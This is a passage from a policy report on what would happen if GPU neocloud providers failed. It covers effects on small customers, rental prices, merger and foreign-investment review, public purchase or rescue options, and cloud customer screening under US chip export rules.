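| Nebius | $4.50 | From October 1 |
| CoreWeave | $6.16 | Eight GPUs at a time |
| Amazon | $6.88 | Eight-GPU machine |
| Microsoft | $12.29 | Customers must apply for a quota |

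A team that moved from Nebius to a hyperscaler would pay 53% more at Amazon and nearly three times as much at Microsoft. These price gaps give a rough idea of how much small users depend on neoclouds. According to Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026), four H100 machines at a hyperscaler could cost nearly $300,000 a month during the shortage that first drove startups and researchers to neoclouds.

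Hyperscalers also give startups free credits, but at Amazon's listed rate, $100,000 of credits would pay for 64 H100s for only about nine days. University researchers depend less on neoclouds, since many use machines that their institution or a national computing center owns.

Some small companies depend on neoclouds indirectly, by paying inference startups, which run AI models for other businesses, often on chips leased from cloud companies. These startups were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and some had begun buying chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

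Prices for small customers had risen sharply even without a large failure. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ*, reported that Nebius charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 in May and $4.50 from October, a 53% increase. The new prices applied to a fairly small part of Nebius's business, so hourly customers paid more while those with long contracts did not.

Many small customers also had to commit for longer than they wanted. In July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted to be paid in full in advance. Inference startups would not sign for more than a year. Other startups accepted fewer GPUs, a different GPU model or a start date far in the future.

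Small customers also had fewer alternatives than the number of providers suggested. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracked 323 GPU clouds in September, but only 19 earned a medal for quality. It also said that "GPU supply has gone to zero".

### The first weeks after a failure

A small customer may get only a few days' notice that a service is closing. On Friday, March 20, 2026, the GPU cloud CUDO Compute told users that it would end its public on-demand service the following Wednesday. *Planned maintenance* (CUDO Compute, 2026) warned that the company would delete any data left on the service and that users had to make their own backups. The closure affected six data centers in Europe and North America.

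While compute was scarce, CUDO closed the service that small customers used, so that it could concentrate on dedicated clusters and reserved capacity. It had not defaulted. A neocloud in Chapter 11 would probably give customers more time than CUDO did.

Genesis Cloud, a GPU cloud in Munich, may have failed outright, but the evidence is thin. Bizety's undated post *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* relies on a Reddit discussion and the company's homepage, which added "i.L." (the German abbreviation for "in liquidation") to the company's name. A solvent German company can also go into liquidation, so the label does not prove that Genesis defaulted.

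Genesis had raised only $6.6 million. In less than a year it cut the hourly price of one older consumer chip from 90 cents to 30 cents, and it later began offering H100s, which cost far more to buy. Bizety suspects that falling prices and expensive new hardware contributed to its closure but calls the causes speculative.

Genesis had claimed more than 20,000 customers in *AI and HPC in the Nordics*, a case study by the internet exchange DE-CIX, while LinkedIn listed 24 employees. With more than 800 customers per employee, Genesis could hardly have helped them all move. There seems to be no public account of whether the customers recovered their data or any money they had paid in advance.

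Suppose a smaller provider charges the same rate as Nebius, $4.50 per GPU-hour, and a team pays it $207,360 in advance for 64 H100s for 30 days (46,080 GPU-hours). If the provider shuts down after ten days, the team could lose the $138,240 it paid for the remaining 20.

The interruption itself may cost little. If the team saves a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) every three hours, it loses an average of 90 minutes' work, worth about $430. But if the only checkpoints are on the provider's disks and the team can't reach them, it loses all ten days' work, worth about $69,000.

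Moving a large dataset can take days. In Nanos, Nishball and Shen's tests, the typical cloud downloaded a model at about 3.4 gigabits a second. At that speed, moving 50 terabytes takes 33 hours. At one gigabit a second, it takes 4.6 days, almost as long as CUDO's notice period. Many customers may also be trying to copy their data at the same time.

The 20 unused days cost the team $138,240. The team would normally have only an unsecured claim for that money. At the recovery rates in the earlier bankruptcy example, it would eventually get back about $55,000 in the credit shock or $14,000 in the demand shock.

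The team also has to find other chips. Finishing the job at Amazon's listed rate would cost $211,000, more than the original price of the whole month. Greg Clark of the IT services company GDT told Kulp that customers could not count on finding replacement capacity while demand exceeded supply.

A team that is only training a model can wait. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Kulp that moving such work would be "a nuisance, maybe some delay". Moving a product that people are using is harder, because the model, its data and the connections to customers all have to work at the new provider before the old one stops.

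### How customers can prepare

The cheapest protection is to keep data and recent checkpoints with a second provider. Clark recommends choosing in advance where to move. McDonald, another expert Kulp interviewed, suggests practicing the move. A practice run should reveal slow transfers and missing software while the old cluster still works.

Clark also suggests running the most important work at two providers at once. For the 64-GPU team, this would double the cost to about $415,000, so it makes more sense for a live product than for a training run that can restart from a checkpoint.

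McDonald advises customers to check what their contract says about a change of control and how much notice they must give before leaving. They should also check which company is selling them the service. For example, the German group Northern Data sells cloud services through an Irish subsidiary, while other subsidiaries provide central services and run sites in Norway, according to BTW Media. A customer's contract might be with a company that owns few of the chips, and its claim for its prepayment would then be against that company.

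Customers can limit their losses by paying monthly, although in 2026 small customers often couldn't get those terms. Clark says legal and finance staff should help plan for a neocloud's failure, which may develop over several weeks. SemiAnalysis tells customers to keep server logs and screenshots in case they need to claim credits for downtime. In its experience, only the best-rated providers offered these credits without being asked.

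Mueller would watch whether a neocloud can pay its debts and deliver the capacity it has promised. Computer Weekly suggests starting to leave a provider that falls behind on new GPUs. CoreWeave would not have shown that sign, because it was getting Nvidia's newest systems early even as its bonds fell. Small private providers may not publish accounts, so their customers have to rely more on short commitments and backups.

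Backups also guard against dangers other than insolvency. In November 2026, a security breach forced Rackspace to close its Spot cloud platform (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*).

### What would happen to prices and availability?

The 64-GPU job would cost much more or less depending on what happened to rents:

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 46,080 GPU-hours | GPUs that $207,360 buys for 30 days |
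|---|---|---|
| $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | $207,360 | 64 |
| $5.85 (30% higher) | $269,568 | 49 |
| $2.25 (half) | $103,680 | 128 |

Neither change would be extraordinary. Nebius's price rose by more than 30% between May and October, and H100s rented for less than $2 an hour in late 2024. Teams can also save a lot by shopping around. In mid-October an index of completed neocloud deals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the job would cost about $126,000.

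In a credit shock, neoclouds that serve small customers would have the most trouble borrowing. Nishball and colleagues estimated in July that a large neocloud could borrow at about 5.6% for a cluster with a hyperscaler's backing, but would need unsecured debt at about 10% for a cluster meant for short-term renters. In their model, the higher rate cuts the pretax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

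If the margin kept falling at the same pace, it would reach about minus 5% at an interest rate of 15%, roughly what CoreWeave's bonds yielded in the autumn. Raising rents by about 11% would restore the 5.4% margin. Higher interest alone would therefore not explain a 30% increase in rents, which would more likely come from a shortage if lenders refused to finance new clusters for small customers at any interest rate.

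Contract terms could exclude a small team even if it could afford the hourly price. At $4.50 an hour per GPU, renting 64 GPUs for a year costs $2.5 million. If a neocloud required a one-year contract paid up front, the team would have to pay 12 times the cost of its 30-day job.

A larger startup might sign the contract and sublet the months it didn't need. Brokers said some were already doing this, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, describes, citing one broker, a well-known startup that was reselling spare compute while earning tens of millions of dollars a month. These sublets could help small teams after a failure, but the supply depends on how much other startups have overestimated their needs.

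Nvidia's promises to rent unsold GPUs could help too. Nishball and colleagues say Nvidia wants neoclouds to offer more short rentals, including some for less than a year, to customers other than hyperscalers and large AI developers. In return for guaranteeing a price, Nvidia takes part of any rent above it. If Nvidia's share were 40%, a neocloud charging $6.75 an hour in the first year would keep $5.52.

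SpaceX and neoclouds supported by Nvidia were already adding to the short-term supply in late 2026, so a credit shock would not necessarily make short-term rentals scarce if companies with money choose to offer them.

If demand fell sharply, small customers could bargain again, because providers with idle chips would have good reason to accept shorter contracts and smaller deposits. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis described GPU rental as a buyers' market and found that earlier enthusiasm had cooled (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025).

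The team that lost its provider after ten days would also pay less overall in a demand shock than in a credit shock, even though it would recover less of its prepayment. If rents fell to half the original rate in a demand shock, finishing the job would cost $69,000, or about $55,000 after the team recovered $14,000. If rents rose 30% in a credit shock, finishing would cost $180,000, or about $124,000 after it recovered about $56,000. The team would have to pay for the new chips long before it received anything from the bankruptcy.

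### Would a crash make compute cheap for everyone?

A crash would most help teams whose budgets don't depend on the AI boom. If prices halved, a university lab with a fixed grant could rent twice as many GPUs. A startup whose funding also halved could rent no more than before, and one that couldn't raise money at all would gain nothing from low prices.

Older chips would still be useful for much research. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on rented hardware costs 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. A lab that kept its chips busy a quarter of the time would pay about four times as much per token, but that could still be affordable for testing or adapting existing models.

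Buying repossessed chips would suit fewer teams. At the middle of Spheron's price range, 64 new H100s cost $1.92 million without servers. If their value fell to a quarter of that, as in the earlier demand-shock example, a lab could buy them for $480,000. Running each chip would cost 60 cents an hour, as assumed earlier, which is $1.65 less than renting one at $2.25. The lab would need to run all 64 nonstop for more than six months to recover the purchase price, and longer to recover the cost of servers and networking too.

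The lab would also need somewhere to put the chips. The 64 chips can draw 45 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, and many university computer rooms can't spare that much power. Repairs would be easier to manage. At the 9% annual failure rate cited earlier, about six chips would fail in a year, so the lab might cope with one good engineer and some spares.

Minimum rental sizes would still exclude some users. A student who needs one H100 from CoreWeave has to rent eight, for $49.24 an hour. Small teams can use the newer 72-chip racks only if an operator divides them up. In a glut, more operators would probably divide them, as long as the rent covered the cost of the extra work.

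Even at half price, the example team could afford only 128 GPUs. That would allow better experiments but is a tiny fraction of what the largest AI developers use.

### How much could public programs provide?

Public programs have far less compute than neoclouds. JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. CoreWeave alone had about 35 times as much compute at the end of 2025. All of JUPITER could run 375 jobs like the example team's at once, but climate scientists, physicists and many others also use it.

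EuroHPC, the European body behind JUPITER, had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These centers offer startups and researchers computing time and technical help. Under EuroHPC's 2025 rules, a small company could apply through a fast lane for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, just enough for the 46,080-hour job.

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers time on government supercomputers, along with donated compute from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. At launch, this added up to roughly a few thousand H100s.

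Government supercomputers would keep running through a credit shock, but more people would apply to use them. Compute donated by companies is less certain in a demand shock, when companies might give away idle capacity or cut donations to save money. Researchers must also apply and wait for approval, so public compute suits planned projects better than runs interrupted by the sudden loss of a cluster.

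## Could competition authorities or public buyers change the outcome?

Competition authorities could stop a hyperscaler from buying a large neocloud outright. Their case would be strongest in a credit shock, when other buyers want the chips too. They have much less power over leases, guarantees and new chip orders, which can move compute to hyperscalers without a merger. Public buyers could keep some clusters open to researchers, but would struggle to find the money in time.

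### How fast is US merger review?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large purchases of shares, assets or stakes in unincorporated businesses, according to Grimes's *Global Merger Notification Guide*. In 2026 the notification threshold was about $134 million.

The companies must then wait, normally for 30 days. The wait is 15 days for a sale through a US bankruptcy court, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Does a Bankruptcy Proceeding Change the HSR Filing Process*, and Mondaq notes that the court cannot approve the sale until that period ends. FTC staff have said that the shorter period does not apply to a foreign bankruptcy, so if a hyperscaler bought Nscale out of a British insolvency and needed a US filing, it would wait the full 30 days.

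Competition agencies can issue a "second request" for documents, which puts the deal on hold until the buyer supplies them. In a bankruptcy sale, the agencies then have 10 days to decide whether to sue, instead of 30, according to White & Case (2020). Each bidder files separately, so the agencies can review bids from a hyperscaler and a smaller competitor at the same time.

Supplying the documents takes much longer than any of these waiting periods. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), by ACT | The App Association, an industry group that favors lighter review, puts the average merger investigation in 2025 at 12.3 months. The Justice Department has since introduced a narrower second request with a faster timetable, which might suit a seller that is running out of cash (Law360, *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*).

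### Which purchases would look illegal?

The FTC and DOJ still use merger guidelines from 2023, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. An FTC lawyer told Brown that the guidelines were helping the agency with AI mergers in particular (*US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, 2026).

Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or leaves the merged company with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption in court.

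Few purchases would reach these thresholds, given the ownership shares assumed earlier. Even if Google, the largest owner, bought CoreWeave, the index would reach only 1,450 and Google would own 29% of the world's AI compute.

But ownership of all AI chips is probably the wrong market. The agencies would ask what a customer could switch to, and a startup can't rent the chips that Instagram uses to choose ads. In a market limited to AI clusters for rent in the United States, the largest clouds could have much bigger shares. No public source seems to measure that market, so both sides would argue over its boundaries before they discussed the index.

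### A case with two bidders

Suppose a bankrupt neocloud has 8% of the US market for renting AI clusters. It owes $2.2 billion to secured lenders and $1.6 billion to bondholders. A hyperscaler with 28% of the market bids $3 billion for it, and a smaller cloud with 4% bids $2.4 billion. Two other companies have 24% and 16% of the market, and 20 small ones have 1% each.

| | Hyperscaler buys | Smaller cloud buys |
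|---|---|---|
| Price | $3.0bn | $2.4bn |
| Buyer's share afterwards | 36% | 12% |
| Concentration index (1,716 before) | 2,164 | 1,780 |
| Presumed harmful? | Yes | No |
| Secured lenders | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Bondholders | 50 cents on the dollar | 12.5 cents on the dollar |

The hyperscaler could plead the failing-firm defense, which allows an otherwise illegal merger if the target would have dropped out anyway. The guidelines, following Supreme Court decisions, set three conditions:

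1. The target probably faces business failure, which usually means that it can't pay its debts in the near future.
2. It has little or no prospect of reorganizing, including through Chapter 11.
3. The buyer is the only one available. The target must have made a real effort to find an alternative that would keep its assets in the market and do less harm to competition.

The neocloud clearly meets the first condition. In a credit shock it would probably fail the second, because its chips are rented out and earn more than they cost to run, so lenders could swap debt for shares and keep the company going.

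The third condition depends on the smaller bid. The agencies count any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative, however far below the best offer it is. Liquidation value is the most the assets would fetch for use outside the market. If that is $1.5 billion, the smaller cloud's $2.4 billion bid counts, and the defense fails.

Liquidation value could be an awkward test for GPUs, though. If the market is renting out clusters, an AI developer that wants the servers for its own models is outside that market. If such a developer would pay $2.6 billion, the smaller cloud's offer would be below liquidation value, and the hyperscaler would have a better argument.

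In a demand shock, the smaller cloud might not bid, which would help the hyperscaler meet the third condition, that there is no reasonable alternative buyer. The second condition, that the failing company could not reorganize in bankruptcy, would still be hard to meet if its chips earned more than they cost to run, because a court could cut its debts. But the agencies might see less reason to fight the sale if chips sat idle across the market.

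The threat of a long review could make the hyperscaler lose to the smaller cloud even if nobody sued, because a bankruptcy court can prefer a lower bid that is more certain to close. At the 2% monthly loss of value used earlier, a ten-month investigation could also take $600 million off a $3 billion bid and erase its lead, though rent collected in the meantime would make up for much of that if the customers stayed.

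If competition authorities blocked the hyperscaler's bid, bondholders would get $200 million from the smaller cloud instead of $800 million from the hyperscaler. Suppose lenders to similar companies expected a 10% chance of default each year, and expected the best bid to fail on competition grounds in half of those defaults. They would want about 1.9 percentage points more interest on unsecured debt to cover the extra loss. Neoclouds that serve small customers depend most on unsecured debt, so a policy meant to protect independent clouds would also make it more expensive to start one.

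Blocking a sale can also fail to save the competitor. In January 2024 a US judge stopped JetBlue from buying Spirit, a low-fare airline, for $3.8 billion. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025.

### Transfers that merger review could miss

Merger law applies to acquisitions, but a company can use a cluster without acquiring it. A lease usually needs no merger filing unless it covers most of the asset's economic life, and Anthropic's six-month lease of Colossus 1 covered far less. A customer that takes over a service contract, as Microsoft might with a neocloud's supplier agreements, would not normally have to file either.

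Lenders that take chips or an SPV's shares after a default are generally exempt too, if they made the loan in the ordinary course of business. The exemption would not cover a hyperscaler that later bought the cluster from them.

Whether a guarantor must file depends on what it receives. At Lake Mariner, Google could take over as tenant, which would probably need no filing, or pay a fee and receive a stake in the landlord. A stake in a limited-liability company can require a filing only if it gives the holder at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company is wound up. The 70% stake in the earlier example would meet that test, but a 40% stake would not. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that Google's support for Anthropic's rent in Kentucky similarly shows how financing a site can secure rights to its capacity.

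A transfer that doesn't require notification can still be illegal. National Law Review describes the $6.3 million bankruptcy sale of an Alabama steel mill's assets, which was too small to require notification. A competing group sued the buyer under the antitrust laws, and an appeals court let the case go ahead. State attorneys general can also sue, and they challenged two large media mergers in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*.

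The largest gap in merger review is that it can't stop a company from ordering new chips. In the earlier example, hyperscalers gained more by taking over neoclouds' future orders than by buying all their existing chips.

### How EU and UK rules differ

The European Commission's version of the failing-firm defense has a stricter final condition, which is that the failing company's assets would inevitably leave the market without the merger. A merger involving a working cluster would hardly ever meet that condition in a credit shock, because somebody would still run the chips.

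The European Commission may become more receptive to large mergers. Its draft guidelines of April 30, 2026 give more weight to scale, resilience and efficiency, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026). Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that, as of September, the Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year.

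Companies don't have to notify the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger, but the CMA can investigate one even after the deal closes. It also defines mergers broadly. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection in 2024, the CMA treated the hiring as a merger, though it then cleared the deal. The CMA might therefore be able to review a takeover of a neocloud's engineers and contracts even if the deal needed no US filing.

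A failing-firm case can also weaken quickly if credit markets recover. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally accepted that Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, would collapse without an investment from Amazon, because the pandemic had cut off other funding. By June markets had recovered and the CMA withdrew that finding, though it cleared the investment on other grounds. A neocloud that can't borrow in October may likewise be able to by the following spring.

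In July 2025 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, finished its *Cloud services market investigation*. It found that Amazon and Microsoft both held significant market power, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. It recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on them. Each had 30% to 40% of the market, and Google had 5% to 10%, according to ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation*.

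In March 2026 the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on the fees for moving data out and on making their cloud services work with competitors', according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. Cheaper data transfers would help customers leave a failing cloud or its new owner, but they wouldn't increase the number of GPUs available elsewhere.

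### What if the buyer is a sovereign fund?

A sovereign fund with little compute of its own would raise few competition concerns. In the United States, its main hurdle would be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security.

CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreign buyer control of a US business, and some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A fund owned by a foreign government must file in advance if it buys a large enough stake in such a company. A neocloud doesn't count as such a company just because it owns advanced chips, but a cautious buyer would file anyway, since CFIUS can reopen a deal it hasn't cleared.

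A full review normally takes up to 45 days, an investigation another 45, and a presidential decision 15 more. Together these can take 105 days, longer than the ten weeks between Poolin's bankruptcy filing and its scheduled sale hearing, so a sovereign fund would need to file early or join a group led by an American buyer. In October 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, joined such a group with BlackRock and others, which agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion.

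CFIUS usually has no jurisdiction over a fund that only lends money, but it can gain jurisdiction if the fund takes over the borrower after a default. It can also approve a purchase on conditions, such as having an American company run the cluster.

The UK requires approval for large stakes in sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure, even if the buyer is British. In the EU, member states screen deals for security risks, and the Commission can examine foreign state subsidies behind a large takeover.

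### Could a buyer have to keep capacity open?

Antitrust agencies could let a hyperscaler buy a neocloud if it promised to keep renting some of the chips to outside customers. They could write the promise into a merger settlement, which a court or the FTC would enforce. This option is inferred from settlements in other industries, as no published proposal seems to apply such a condition to a failed neocloud.

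Suppose the hyperscaler in the two-bidder case had to offer 10,000 chips to outsiders for three years, and earned $1 an hour less on each chip than it would have by using the chip itself. The condition would cost it about $260 million. If it lowered its bid by that much, creditors would still get $340 million more than from the smaller cloud.

The strongest objection is that such promises are hard to enforce. When Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster in 2010, it promised not to retaliate against concert venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the Justice Department said it had repeatedly broken that promise. A hyperscaler could technically comply by offering its oldest chips on unattractive terms, so a settlement would need to specify chip models, contract lengths and a way to set prices.

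In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer opposes letting the largest technology companies buy neoclouds in a fire sale and proposes treating cloud services as a utility. Utility regulation would cover existing capacity as well as failed companies' chips, but it would probably need new legislation. Scherer's ban would reduce competition among bidders in a credit shock, because the companies it excludes would be some of the few with money.

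### Could governments buy or lease the chips?

In the most developed plan, Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress authorize national laboratories and state computing centers to buy stranded data centers and turn them into a public cloud, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource. It also cites a plan by Pranav Nathan and Melanie Hsieh for companies to lease excess compute to government systems.

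At the prices in the earlier examples, $1 billion of new servers contains about 19,000 chips, somewhat fewer than JUPITER. Two years later they might cost $600 million in a credit shock or $188 million in a demand shock. Running them would cost another $100 million a year:

| | Credit shock | Demand shock |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and run for four years | $1.0bn, or $1.50 per chip-hour | $0.59bn, or $0.88 per chip-hour |
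| Lease for one year | $416m, or $2.50 per chip-hour | $231m, or $1.39 per chip-hour |

Buying chips costs less per hour than leasing them only if researchers keep the chips busy and the chips last four years. Under a lease, the owner handles repairs and bears the risk that the chips become obsolete.

Congress would normally have to fund a public purchase of GPUs. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the president could acquire them for a public cloud under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing strategically important supplies. That argument is harder to make in a glut, when there is no supply problem to solve, and the government would still have to pay for the GPUs.

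Speed is the biggest obstacle. Poolin's sale shows that a bankruptcy auction can finish in a few months, while a new federal program could take much longer. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, also warns in *government's role in AI* that swings in public budgets damage partnerships and drive away skilled staff. A laboratory that bought a cluster and lost its operating budget a year later would own 19,000 aging chips it couldn't afford to run.

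Public purchases could also rescue lenders. Ramzanali warns governments not to bid up prices, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists subsidizing incumbent companies among the risks of public compute. A government that bids low protects taxpayers, but creditors then recover little more than they would have without its bid. A fixed maximum price, announced before the auction, would limit the subsidy. The government could also avoid bidding by leasing from the winner after the sale.

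### What about rescue loans?

A government could also lend to a neocloud or guarantee its debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrew it after public outrage. No detailed plan to rescue neoclouds seems to have followed, so we can again only infer the terms of such a loan.

In late November 2026, insuring $10 billion of CoreWeave's debt would have cost about $1.3 billion a year. A free government guarantee of the same size would be worth roughly that much a year to CoreWeave. The expected cost to taxpayers would be lower, but they could lose several billion dollars if CoreWeave defaulted.

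The Federal Reserve could not make such a loan to CoreWeave alone. Since 2010, its emergency lending has had to be open to a broad group of borrowers, and it can't lend to insolvent ones. Its 2020 program for buying corporate bonds was mostly limited to companies that had investment-grade ratings when the pandemic began, a test CoreWeave would have failed. Congress could do more by passing a law.

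A bailout would face opposition from both left and right. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to reject a lifeline for the industry. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) makes a conservative case against another taxpayer rescue.

Scherer's main objection to rescues is that a solvent company short of cash can already use Chapter 11, and that rescues encourage others to take bigger risks. This is convincing for existing clusters but less so for new ones, because a bankrupt neocloud could rarely finance them. A rescue loan in a credit shock might keep an independent company building. But other buyers would take most of the chips anyway, so the public would mainly be paying for more varied ownership.

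If Congress did lend, it could ask for something in return, such as the public shareholdings Ramzanali suggests. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes attaching enforceable conditions to federal support and requiring companies that break them to repay it. A loan could, for example, require a neocloud to keep some chips available on short contracts.

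Rescue loans make the least sense in a demand shock, when a neocloud may never earn enough to repay them. The government might then also have to decide what to do about the neoclouds' customers. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier, 2026) proposes turning those two companies into government agencies if investors give up on them. Unless the government renegotiated their compute contracts first, it could then owe rent to the same neoclouds it had declined to rescue.

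## What would happen to cloud customer screening and chip controls?

Cloud providers screen customers by checking who they are and what they use compute for, a practice also called know-your-customer (KYC). Governments increasingly depend on this screening to enforce their rules on AI chips. If neoclouds failed, a few large companies that can afford screening would do more of it. Screening is more at risk before then, while neoclouds are short of money and their chips are passing to lenders that have never screened a cloud customer.

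### Why governments want cloud providers to screen customers

A government can block a chip's export, but it has little control over how the buyer uses the chip once it is sold. Rented compute is easier to control because the provider can limit how much a customer gets and cut it off at any time. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that US cloud providers screen customers much as banks do, but only above a compute threshold high enough to cover only developers of the most advanced models. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

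In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, providers could protect AI models from theft, verify what customers report about their work and cut off customers that break the rules. The paper argues that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, because they already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They can often also tell a large training run from a chatbot answering users.

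*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few companies make the best ones.

But customer screening works only when one company owns the chips and another uses them. No outside provider screens Google DeepMind's use of Google's chips. If a hyperscaler bought a failed neocloud's cluster and trained its own models there, customer screening would no longer cover it.

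### How screening works

Suppose a startup asks to rent 1,000 H100s for a year. A careful provider would go through these steps:

1. It verifies the startup's identity from registration documents, an address and payment details, and compares the name with government blacklists.
2. It finds the beneficial owners, the people or parent companies that ultimately own or control the startup. US banks do this for business accounts, usually for anyone with at least 25%.
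3. It establishes where the startup and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and where the chips are.
4. It works out the scale of use. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is an eighth of the level at which a 2023 US executive order told developers to report a training run.
5. It records what it checked and how much compute the customer used, and repeats the checks if the owners or the use change.
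6. If the customer passes a legal threshold or its answers don't add up, the provider reports this to the government or applies for a license before going on.

The 64-GPU team from the earlier examples would be finished after the first few steps. Its 30-day job is about 1/1,500 of the 2023 reporting threshold.

Ownership is usually the hardest part of customer screening. According to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, belonging to the conglomerate YTL. If that is right, one company provided the building, another ran the chips and a third used them.

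It is also unclear how often a provider should repeat these checks. Even banks, which have run similar checks for years, have no settled schedule. In November 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, proposed changing how often banks must collect ownership details, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

### What US law requires

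For years the US government did not treat renting out compute as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, gave that opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore often legally rent them abroad.

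In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not seem to have finalized any of the proposal. American clouds must still obey sanctions, but no general federal rule appears to require them to verify every customer's identity.

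The rule in force since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is narrower. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that the data center receiving them will supply "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider does not escape the rule by choosing not to ask.

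"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $17 million a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. The threshold applies to a single data center or several linked ones, and seems to count all covered customers together.

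The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to catch almost any AI data center. That is true of data centers that mainly serve large Chinese companies, but one whose only large Chinese customer rented 64 H100s would be at about a twelfth of the threshold.

A data center may also need a license if it starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

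Companies need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Chips for a company headquartered in the US are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements.

The largest gap may be in the United States. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that stay in an American data center, whoever rents them. Most of CoreWeave's clusters are in American data centers. The revoked order and the unfinished 2024 proposal were meant to deal with such rentals.

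The rule took effect before the public could comment, and BIS could still change it because comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

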